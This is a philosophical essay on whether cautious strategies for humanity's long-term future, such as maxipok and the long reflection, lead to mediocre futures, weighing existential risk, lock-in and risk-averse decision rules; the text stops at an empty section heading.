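# Do cautious long-run strategies lead to bland, unambitious futures?

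## The claim, and the strategies it is about

A cautious long-run strategy is a plan for humanity's future that puts avoiding catastrophe and preserving options ahead of reaching any specified ideal. Philosophers have developed several such strategies since 2002, most of them covering centuries or longer. One worry is that a civilisation that faithfully followed such a strategy would end up safe but mediocre.

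Suppose that a civilisation follows such a plan for a thousand years. It could send settlers to other star systems, but it waits because nobody could call them back. A century later its biologists offer to lengthen lives many times over and to widen what a mind can feel and understand. It waits again, because this would change the people who must judge the result. It could also build artificial minds in large numbers, or let its regions try ways of life that they could never reconcile, but it declines both. Each refusal is defensible when it is made. At the end of the thousand years the civilisation is peaceful and in little danger, but it still lives on one planet, in bodies much like ours.

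On some views of value, that is an enormous loss. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time, which comes to about 10^18 years of human life. His lower bound for biological human life in the reachable universe is 10^34 years. If value adds up across lives, the civilisation that stays on Earth forever gets only about one part in 10^16 of the value it could have had.

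### Catastrophe, security and risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, did not count it as an existential catastrophe because humanity could eventually recover. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the loss of potential as being stuck for good with a bad set of futures, and sorts the cases into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples without extinction: a wrecked environment that keeps people at the level of foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime from which humanity can never escape.

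Existential security is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site, quotes Ord's worked example. If the risk stays at 1% per century, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, the risks of all the centuries add up to about 10%, so the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is above 90%. According to the post, a constant risk can also be low enough. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

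The other terms come from decision theory and are applied here to possible futures scored from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best feasible future). The expected value of a plan is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of 100 or 10 has an expected value of 55. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, so it counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Downside risk is the chance and size of the bad outcomes only.

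Two plans show the difference between disliking variance and disliking downside risk. The first gives humanity a 90% chance of a future worth 50 and a 10% chance of one worth 100. The second gives it a 90% chance of 60 and a 10% chance of 10. Both have an expected value of 55 and a variance of 225, so a planner who dislikes variance has no reason to prefer either. A planner who dislikes downside risk prefers the first, because its unlikely outcome is far above the average rather than far below it. People could call either planner cautious, even though the two would steer towards different futures.

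### Who proposed caution, and what for

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the idea its first systematic treatment. He argued that humanity has learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, a method that is useless against a disaster that leaves no chance to learn. He thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

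A year later, Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* for putting safety ahead of speed. On his most conservative estimate, humanity forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. But galaxies last for billions of years, and anyone can now cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, so even a small change in the chance of settling them at all outweighs any realistic change in the date. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years (roughly, one per cent of a billion years).

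This is a utilitarian calculation about the total number of good lives, and its conclusion does not apply to everyone. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. Bostrom accepts that speed matters a good deal more for such a person.

By 2013 Bostrom had added a different kind of reason. We may not know what would count as a great success for humanity, and may not even be able to imagine it yet. If so, it is valuable to keep, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Economists call this option value, the extra value of being able to choose later with better information. Bostrom's ambitious list of what humanity should acquire before choosing included far greater intelligence and judgement, far better global coordination and far more technology, all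 without corrupting its values in the process.

In 2020, Ord turned these ideas into a sequence: reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. The long reflection is a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry collects suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. William MacAskill, who had promoted the long reflection alongside Ord, published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists it among the popular books that carry this general outlook. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposed viatopia as a broader aim for the transition to superintelligent AI. A viatopia is a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out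 to be. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

None of these writers wanted a small future. In the opening pages of *The Precipice*, Ord imagines an end to disease, poverty and injustice, and then trillions of years to explore billions of worlds. He sees caution as the way to get there. The worry about blandness therefore has to be that the proposers' method would defeat their ambition, or at least that their recommendations would not reflect it.

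### Three claims under one complaint

The complaint that caution leads to bland futures can mean that caution narrows the range of outcomes (the range claim), that it lowers the value of the average outcome or the best ones (the value claim), or that it makes the futures researchers recommend vague or timid on paper (the paper claim). Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

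A civilisation might spend a century building defences against engineered pandemics, and succeed. Before the defences, its possible futures scored 0, 60, 80 and 100, all equally likely. The defences remove only the 0, which narrows the range but raises the average from 60 to 80. The plan is also concrete, so only the claim about range holds in this case.

Now suppose a civilisation takes elaborate precautions against a danger that never existed. Its possible futures would have scored 20, 60 and 100, and the precautions lower each score by 5 points, to 15, 55 and 95. The spread is unchanged, but the average and the best outcome are both 5 points lower, so the value claim holds. A planner could have written out the whole scheme in detail.

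Viatopia is the obvious example of a strategy that looks vague on paper. MacAskill declines to name an end-state, and he calls his list of what a viatopia might contain (abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and so on) provisional. He compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. "Get a good education" is a vague description of a life, but that doesn't mean the teenager's possible careers are few or dull.

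The value claim should also distinguish expected value from the value of the best possible future, because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose that a bold civilisation has a 40% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of a future worth 50 and a 10% chance of one worth 100. Its expected value is 35. Caution lowers the chance of extinction to 10% but rules out the future worth 100, leaving a 90% chance of the future worth 50. The value of the best possible future halves, but the expected value rises to 45. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the cautious civilisation has made a mistake.

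"Range" is also ambiguous. Two futures may have the same score and almost nothing else in common, so a narrow band of value could still contain very different worlds. Bostrom made a related point in 2002 about a singleton, his term for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He said such a world could contain a highly diverse ecology of groups and individuals. So strong central coordination against catastrophe is not by itself evidence that people would live alike.

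### Stagnation as a failure of caution

Bostrom would not count the civilisation in the opening example as a success if it stayed that way for ever. In 2002 he included among existential risks a world government, perhaps with a religious or ecological creed, that halts technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to keep itself stable. He wrote that failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. His 2013 classification defines four classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, which means having productive powers and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

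| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable global regime blocks technological change |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and cannot put this right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
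| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys it |

A bland future can count as permanent stagnation or flawed realisation. A civilisation that permanently levels off far below maturity has stagnated, however comfortable it is. One that becomes immensely capable but fills the universe with minds far less happy than they could have been is an example of flawed realisation. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any deep change in human biology might be an existential catastrophe too. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Burning just enough fuel to hover would keep it up for longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and get into space.

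So a strategy that ended in permanent stagnation would have failed by its own standard. This answers only part of the worry, because defining stagnation as failure doesn't prevent institutions from causing it. Ord conceded to Fitch that if people take to heart the idea that humanity must never fail, even once, their institutions might overreach and diminish humanity's potential without anyone noticing.

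It is also hard to tell whether stagnation is permanent. A civilisation that has waited for five hundred years has not stagnated permanently, and Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief on the cosmic scale. In the opening example, the endless series of refusals is a catastrophe even though no single refusal is, but the people living through it cannot know that it is endless. The threshold for flawed realisation is another difficulty, because the category covers futures that achieve "but a small part" of the possible value, and a future worth 40 out of 100 arguably achieves more than that. Such a future could pass as acceptable and still be well short of the best.

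The standard is stricter under some theories of value than others. Most people would call it a triumph if everyone permanently enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. But as the EA Forum's entry on the subject points out, under classical utilitarianism that future might count as a dystopia, because worlds designed for the best possible experiences would contain vastly more value.

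Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition is too demanding. Under it, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as nuclear extinction, and they think few people would accept this. They are probably right about most people's intuitions, though they call for more surveys to find out. They overstate Bostrom's view when they say he counts anything short of the full exploitation of available matter as failure. He requires only that humanity achieve a reasonably large part of its potential, and a mature civilisation need not use every technology within its reach. Still, a reader who shares their objection will see the billion years without major technological progress as a success and will find the value claim much less worrying.

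### What would count as evidence

The claim about the papers is the easiest to check, because the papers already exist. It is stronger if readers cannot tell the recommended futures apart or say what daily life in them would be like. MacAskill's refusal to name a destination supports the claim, though Ord's opening pages are evidence against it. But a vague text is weak evidence about where a strategy would lead, since its author may lack ideas or may be leaving the choice to better-informed people.

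One way to test the range claim is to compare the futures that a cautious strategy and a bolder one make likely from the same starting point, excluding catastrophes from both. If the remaining futures are still more alike under caution, in value or in kind, that supports the claim. If the difference disappears, caution has only removed the worst outcomes. History offers partial evidence. Bostrom observed in 2002 that in many places progress stood still or went backwards for long periods. Such cases show that stagnation is possible, but linking it to caution would also require evidence that people's wish for safety caused it.

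The half of the value claim about the best outcome depends on whether caution has irreversible effects. A cautious institution that nobody could later dissolve would be evidence for it, as would an opportunity that expires during the wait. Delay alone is poor evidence, at least for anyone who accepts the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*.

Caution affects the average value of the future by raising the chance that humanity survives and by lowering the value of the futures in which it does. If failed futures are worth roughly nothing, the average is the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of the surviving futures. Caution that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% then lowers the average only if the surviving futures lose more than about 11% of their value. When it raises the chance from 98% to 99%, a loss of just over 1% is enough. The safer a civilisation already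 is, the less value it can lose to blandness for another percentage point of safety without lowering the average.

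## What avoiding catastrophe does to the range and value of outcomes

Suppose that caution makes catastrophe less likely and changes nothing else, so every future in which humanity survives stays as good as it was. This can widen the range of outcomes, even though the worst ones become less likely. A short calculation shows when it does.

Call the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe q, and let a catastrophe be worth 0. Surviving futures have a mean value m and a standard deviation s (the square root of their variance, which measures spread in the same units as value). The expected value of the future as a whole is q·m. Its variance is the average of the squared values minus the square of the average value. The average of the squared values is q(s² + m²), since catastrophes add nothing to it, and the square of the average is q²m². Subtracting gives:

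variance = q·s² + q(1 − q)·m²

The term q·s² comes from differences between surviving futures, and it grows with q because those differences only matter if humanity survives. The term q(1 − q)·m² comes from uncertainty about survival itself. It is largest when the chance of survival is 50% and falls to zero when survival is certain.

Suppose m is 1 and caution raises q from 0.8 to 0.9. If half of the surviving futures are worth 0.5 and half 1.5, s is 0.5. If four in five are worth 0.4 and the rest 3.4, the mean is still 1 but s is 1.2.

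| Spread of surviving futures | Variance at q = 0.8 | Variance at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 0.200 + 0.160 = 0.360 | 0.225 + 0.090 = 0.315 |
| s = 1.2 | 1.152 + 0.160 = 1.312 | 1.296 + 0.090 = 1.386 |

So the same gain in safety narrows the range when surviving futures are fairly alike and widens it when they differ a lot. For this step from 0.8 to 0.9, the variance rises when s is more than about 0.84 times m. As survival approaches certainty, the threshold approaches m. When q is below one half, any small gain in safety raises the variance, however alike the surviving futures are.

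If no surviving future is worse than extinction, s can exceed m on the 0-to-100 scale only when m is below 50. Someone who expects surviving futures to average about 80 should therefore expect further safety to narrow the range of outcomes, at least once survival is likely, while someone who expects most surviving futures to be poor and a few to be superb should expect it to widen the range.

People who complain about bland futures probably care more about losing the best outcomes than about variance. In the example with s = 1.2, avoiding catastrophe makes every surviving future an eighth more likely, including the best, so the chance of a future worth 3.4 rises from 16% to 18%. Safety alone therefore can't make the future mediocre. The value claim holds only if caution also makes the surviving futures worse on average or cuts off the best of them.

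### What maxipok leaves out

Maxipok is the rule of maximising q, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, regardless of m, the value of the surviving futures. If two plans have the same q, the rule gives no reason to prefer the one whose surviving futures are 10% better.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, credits Nick Beckstead with arguing in 2013 that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. Preventing a catastrophe is one way to improve that trajectory, but there may be others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi for Forethought, offers a way to measure how much each kind of improvement contributes.

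They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which people simply waste the time or money they control. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future given that they do avoid it. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. (In the terms of the earlier calculation, P is q and K is m.) If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action raises the expected value of the future by PxKx − PbKb, which equals:

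(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from making survival more likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from making the future better, given survival. Either can be negative. An asteroid defence that changed nothing else would have only existential impact, while better treatment of future digital minds might have mostly trajectory impact.

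The main example is a strong world government. Suppose small terrorist groups become able to build bioweapons that could kill everyone. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

Let Kb be 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is a gain of 0.01 × 1, or 1%. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 5%. Overall, the world government reduces expected value by 4% of the value of a surviving future. People who followed maxipok would form it anyway, "saving the world in a way that makes it worse", as MacAskill and Assadi put it in *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper. They would do so because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential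 catastrophe.

In this example, a single decision makes the world safer, more uniform and less valuable, which is the complaint about blandness. But MacAskill and Assadi chose the numbers, and the verdict depends on them. If the risk had started above 5%, the world government would have been the better choice. It would also be better if the threat kept coming back. A risk of 1% per century adds up to about 6% over six centuries, so a civilisation with most of its value still ahead of it would do better to accept the 5% loss. The example shows that maxipok can go wrong, but not how often real decisions resemble this one.

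Forethought's paper makes the rule testable by replacing it with a claim that is either true or false. The claim is that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. For instance, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. In the world-government case, the best choice is to refuse, and refusing has no existential impact. If even one of the highest-stakes decisions is like that, the strict claim is false.

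### When maxipok would cost nothing

We would lose nothing by following maxipok if all surviving futures were about equally good. Bostrom came close to saying this in his 2013 reply to Beckstead, where he wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many roughly equally likely scenarios vary continuously in value.

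MacAskill and Assadi turn this thought into an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, the possible values of the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe cluster at two levels, near zero and very high, with little probability in between, and no action can move a future out of these clusters. According to the post *How binary is longterm value*, reducing existential risk looks especially useful if value is roughly binary, but working on several kinds of trajectory change makes more sense if value is spread evenly.

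If Dichotomy is true, the worry about mediocrity mostly disappears. Almost no futures would resemble a safe and comfortable civilisation worth 40 out of 100, and a civilisation that avoided catastrophe would be close to the best possible. The range claim would still hold in a sense, because the surviving futures would be alike in all being excellent. s would therefore be close to 0, and the variance would fall as the probability of survival rose above one half.

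The clusters would have to be extremely narrow, though. MacAskill and Assadi get from Dichotomy to maxipok by also assuming that people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. Suppose every surviving future is worth between 90 and 100, which most people would call a clear split between success and failure. A world government that lowered the future's value from 100 to 95 to gain one percentage point of survival would still be a mistake, because that percentage point is worth only about one point of value. The upper cluster would have to be much narrower than one point before people could safely ignore differences within it.

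Dichotomy also looks doubtful on its face. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator at the head of a global regime that never falls. The dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or almost anything in between, and the value of the future would depend on which.

Even so, they take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously. The first is that surviving societies will converge on the good. The second is that value might have a low ceiling, which most surviving futures would nearly reach. The third is that the best uses of resources might be so valuable that anything less is worth almost nothing by comparison. They find none of these arguments sufficient, partly because groups with different values may divide the universe's resources, which would produce futures of intermediate value.

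Their other general objection rests on uncertainty. If nobody knows whether the distribution of value has two sharp peaks or a broad hump, the sensible estimate is a mixture of the two, which has substantial probability in the middle. In the world-government case, let d be the probability that Dichotomy is true. If Dichotomy is true, assume that the world government does not change the value of surviving futures, so forming it gains 1%. If Dichotomy is false, forming the government loses 4%. The expected gain is positive only if d is above 80%.

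This calculation assumes that the stakes are equal under both theories. If surviving futures would be ten times as valuable under Dichotomy, the 1% gain counts for ten times as much, and a probability of about 29% is enough to justify the world government. MacAskill and Assadi concede that, for this reason, the simple argument from uncertainty is too quick. They resist weighting the theories by their stakes because an even more extreme theory would soon dominate the decision, however unlikely it was. Philosophers have no agreed method for comparing amounts of value across moral theories, so this part of the dispute is open.

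### Do surviving societies converge on the good?

In the same reply to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would, over time, "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. They compare this to gravity, which pulls an object all the way to a planet once it comes close enough.

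Cultural evolution might push every surviving society towards the same arrangement, whether or not that arrangement is good or anybody would choose it. If it were worth 40 out of 100, the future would be uniform and disappointing, but caution would not be the cause, because a bolder civilisation would end up with the same arrangement.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines in detail the hope that convergence will lead to a near-best future. For that to happen, most people with power would have to agree, their view would have to be correct, and they would have to want to act on it. The last condition is demanding because people can be committed to a particular cause rather than to doing whatever is best. For example, someone who works hard against poverty because she believes it is the best thing to do may carry on even after learning that something else would do more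 good. Convergence will lead to a near-best future only if enough people would change course in her position.

Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. This agreement is a reason for optimism, but a limited one, because health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose. Agreement on them is little evidence of what people would do once they had plenty of both. Some philosophers, for example, think that wellbeing consists in pleasure, and others that it consists in getting what one wants. Both groups can support the same hospital, but given enough technology, the first might aim for an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider worse than an ordinary life.

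Forethought adds that people have so far done little moral reflection, so their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People also conform because dissent is penalised, so some of today's agreement may last only as long as the pressure does. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

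Moral progress is another reason for hope, since prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries. But we judge that improvement by the values it gave us. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now see a move towards authoritarian values as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they may not do well once machines do most of the work. And much past progress came from people who campaigned for themselves. Chickens, of which humans kill some 200 million a day, can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complained about how people treated them.

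Some people would even dispute the direction of the trend. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible across all lives, could complain that the US population would now be over a billion if fertility had never fallen below four children per woman. Forethought also suggests that, from this perspective, very cautious attitudes to new technology are moral regress because they have held back nuclear power and new medicines. The literature on convergence rarely bears directly on blandness, but it does here, because people in the same civilisation may disagree about whether its caution is an achievement or a loss.

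#### Better advice and greater wealth

Future people will probably have superintelligent AI advisers. These advisers could certainly correct many factual errors and slips in reasoning, and they might settle questions that philosophers have been unable to answer. In an earlier book, Bostrom speculated that human brains may be as badly suited to philosophy as dogs are to walking on their hind legs. Forethought expects that each person could also run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

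Better advice would remove some disagreement, but people would still have to decide which starting beliefs to keep, which methods of reflection to trust and whether to act on the results. Politicians today usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. Future people may do the same with machines. They may also reject as alien the conclusions they would reach if they were wiser. Forethought compares this to trying to quickly convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

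As people get richer, they may spend a larger share of their wealth on doing good. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is ln x + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the last, while each unit she spends on doing good adds 0.001. She therefore spends only on herself until x reaches 1,000, when another unit would also add just 0.001, and spends the rest on doing good. With a fortune of 1,000,000 units, she spends 0.1% on herself and 99.9% on doing good, even though her concern for others is very weak. If almost everyone has at least a little of this concern, an extremely rich civilisation might devote nearly all its resources to doing good.

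The mathematics is right, but it favours any desire, moral or not, whose satisfaction keeps rising with spending. A selfish person might value twice as many years of life, or twice as many galaxies, twice as highly. A religious ruler might want endless temples. Rivals competing to be the richest can also use unlimited resources, even though each would be content once he had won.

By Forethought's figures, billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought accepts that this is weak evidence about the future, since fortunes could become millions or billions of times larger. But it doesn't suggest that giving quickly becomes the main use of wealth as fortunes grow.

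Patience might favour altruists over longer periods. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population would grow. But selfish people and fanatics can be patient too. If the most important decisions come early, patient altruists may not have gained enough influence by then to determine them.

#### Two views of moral truth

Moral realists think there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, people's moral beliefs are more likely to converge, but the truth may be strange and demanding. Some realists hold that believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people to act on it. In that case, people who suspect that the truth would demand a lot of them have a reason not to learn it. Other realists think people can accept a moral claim without being motivated by it, so society might agree on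 what is best and still do something else.

If there is no such truth, people can only work out what they would value after reflecting in the way they think best. Their conclusions might motivate them more, but it is hard to see why everyone's would match. Forethought points out that even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, how to rank experiences that no human has ever had, and which physical structures produce the best experiences most efficiently. Shared human preferences are too vague to settle these questions.

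I find no gap in the argument against near-complete convergence, but it depends on a premise: that a near-best future is a narrow target.

If a free, peaceful and happy world has most of the value that any future could have, today's broad agreement might be nearly enough to reach it. Partial agreement could also achieve much of that value if people with different values traded with one another.

MacAskill has revised his estimate of the average value of surviving futures as he considered these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1% of what was achievable. He later raised it to nearly 10%, and now puts it at 5% to 10%. These figures are judgements, and nobody has a way to measure the quantity. If the average is this low, a small improvement in surviving futures can be worth as much as a large increase in the chance of survival. Suppose that surviving futures are worth 8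 out of 100 on average and the chance of survival is 80%, so the expected value is 6.4. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would increase the expected value to 7.2, and so would raising the average value of surviving futures from 8 to 9.

The range would probably widen with safety too. If the average of 8 came from an 8% chance of a perfect future and a 92% chance of a nearly worthless one, the standard deviation s would be about 27, more than three times the mean m. On estimates this low, most of the shortfall has little to do with caution, because people would miss the best futures by not agreeing on them or not wanting them. A bolder civilisation could miss them for the same reasons.

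### Do early choices last?

Another possible defence of Maxipok doesn't need Dichotomy. Perhaps futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously, but nothing people do now, short of a catastrophe, will affect which of them comes about. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all disappear over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism.

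Caution can do permanent damage only if early choices can have permanent effects. If the effects of early choices all fade eventually, much of the worry about caution goes away, because a civilisation that spent a century being timid would end up as adventurous as one that didn't.

The defence doesn't quite support maxipok either. If only extinction has permanent effects, the right rule is to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives. Forethought's paper on maxipok calls this narrower rule Max-PS. A takeover by AI systems that killed every human would be an existential catastrophe on most accounts. But it would leave a civilisation descended from humanity in place, so Max-PS would give no reason to prevent it, a result few supporters of maxipok would welcome.

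MacAskill and Assadi also reject persistence scepticism itself. They think lock-in, in which particular values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They describe two ways lock-in could happen.

The first involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can. Human institutions drift because the people in them die and their successors think differently. A digital enforcer could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. A government that had such a system uphold a constitution might keep that constitution in force indefinitely. The enforcer would still have to apply old rules to circumstances that nobody foresaw, but exact copying would remove the most familiar reason why regimes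 end.

The other route is space settlement. Stars are so far apart that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. Defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds, for instance, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain. If defence is that easy, the first division of space could last, along with the values of whoever took part in it.

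Earlier events could matter by affecting who is in charge when lock-in becomes possible. A dictator might secure power for only ten years, use that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and then gain control of AGI within those twenty years, making a seemingly temporary regime permanent.

None of this has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments about what future technology would allow. But the effects of a choice need not last for ever to outweigh a small gain in safety. In the world-government case, suppose the 5% loss applies only to a fraction f of the future's value and then fades. The loss is 5% × f and the gain in survival is 1%, so Maxipok, which favours accepting the world government, gives the wrong answer whenever f is above one fifth. If most of the future's value lies millions of years ahead, a world government that lasted only a thousand years would do far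 too little damage to outweigh the extra safety.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney considers the objection that the far-future effects of present actions may be nearly impossible to predict. A choice could have permanent effects without anyone being able to tell whether they will be good or bad. The founders of a world government might be confident that it will last but have no idea whether it will make later civilisation 5% worse or 5% better. If those possibilities are equally likely, the expected trajectory impact is zero, so only the gain in survival matters to the decision.

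### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. In comments on the forum version of the paper, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore objects that calling it false is a kind of category mistake (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). Everyone expects a heuristic to fail sometimes, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people could have used.

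On this view, the world-government case proves very little, since any simple rule has counterexamples. Cotton-Barratt also says he might not have accepted the strict version of maxipok even when he broadly supported the rule. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance that works better. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives without showing that people who pursued them would do better on average.

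He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. If a value or institution becomes predictably and permanently locked in and moves civilisation away from the best outcomes, he suggests the result would usually be less than 10% as good as the future without the lock-in. The lock-in would then count as an existential catastrophe, and people who followed maxipok would already be trying to prevent it. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

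If the weaker form were true, maxipok would avoid most of its serious mistakes. A permanent world government that lost only 5% of the future's value would be rare, and the typical bad world government would be a disaster that the rule already covers. But Cotton-Barratt offers this as an intuition, and it is most convincing to people who think that small departures from the best values ruin nearly everything. Someone who thinks that a somewhat too authoritarian and uniform civilisation would still be 95% as good will expect moderate losses to be common, and maxipok would miss all of them.

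MacAskill and Assadi instead propose avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur. They would have people work on any "grand challenge", an event whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world-government decision, at 4%, is forty times that threshold. This rule covers more of what matters, but it is harder to use because people have to judge which institutions and values would make surviving futures better, whereas rival governments could agree to avoid extinction while agreeing on little else.

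Their practical proposals are not especially bold either. They include international agreements to slow the development of AGI, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space. Others would spread power more widely and encourage moral reflection before anything becomes permanent. Several of these amount to waiting, so a planner who gave up maxipok because it ignores the quality of surviving futures could end up more cautious than before. Such a planner would reject the world government because nobody could undo it.

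## What risk-averse decision rules recommend

Every calculation so far has compared plans by expected value. Some philosophers think a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. A planner who does this may accept a modest future even when a bolder plan has a much higher expected value. On one philosopher's numbers, she should prefer to hasten human extinction.

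### Diminishing value and aversion to risk

Many people would rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who make this choice for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so the second $50 is worth less to her than the first. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he is averse to risk itself and would rather be sure of getting something than chance ending up with nothing.

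Suppose that Alice and Bob are planning for humanity. They can choose between a certain future with 30 trillion happy lives and a gamble with an even chance of 100 trillion or none. Alice thinks the value of a future rises with the square root of the number of lives. With lives counted in trillions, the certain future has a value of about 5.5 to her and the gamble has an expected value of 5, so she takes the certain future. Bob thinks every life adds the same amount, so for him the gamble has an expected value of 50 and the certain future has a value of 30. He still takes the certain future, because he does not want to risk having no lives at all.

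Alice and Bob choose the same future. Alice thinks it has more than half the value of the largest future on offer, and she has maximised expected value by her own standard. Bob thinks it has less than a third of that value, so he has to admit that it is mediocre and that he gave up expected value for safety. The complaint that caution lowers the expected value of the future therefore applies to Bob's kind of caution but not to Alice's. The dispute with Alice is about how good a small future is.

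Their choices differ if another 100 trillion happy lives exist somewhere that neither plan affects. The options are then 130 trillion lives for certain, or an even chance of 100 trillion or 200 trillion. Alice now prefers the gamble, which is worth about 12.1 to her, compared with 11.4 for the certain future. Bob still takes the certain future, because the extra lives don't reduce the risk he dislikes.

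Orthodox decision theory holds that a rational person maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much she values each outcome. If she avoids risky bets on money, the theory has to explain this by saying that she values each extra dollar less as she gets richer. Buchak describes two problems with this explanation. The first comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved that if someone refuses a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, and diminishing value is the reason, she must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one if the prize were big enough.

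The other problem is a paradox from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let u be the utility of each prize, with nothing worth 0. The first preference implies that 0.10·u($5m) is greater than 0.11·u($1m), and the second implies the reverse. No value curve can fit both, however sharply it bends. Some theorists conclude that the preferences are irrational, or that people count regret as part of the outcome. Buchak concludes that rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in what they value and believe.

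### Risk-weighted expected utility

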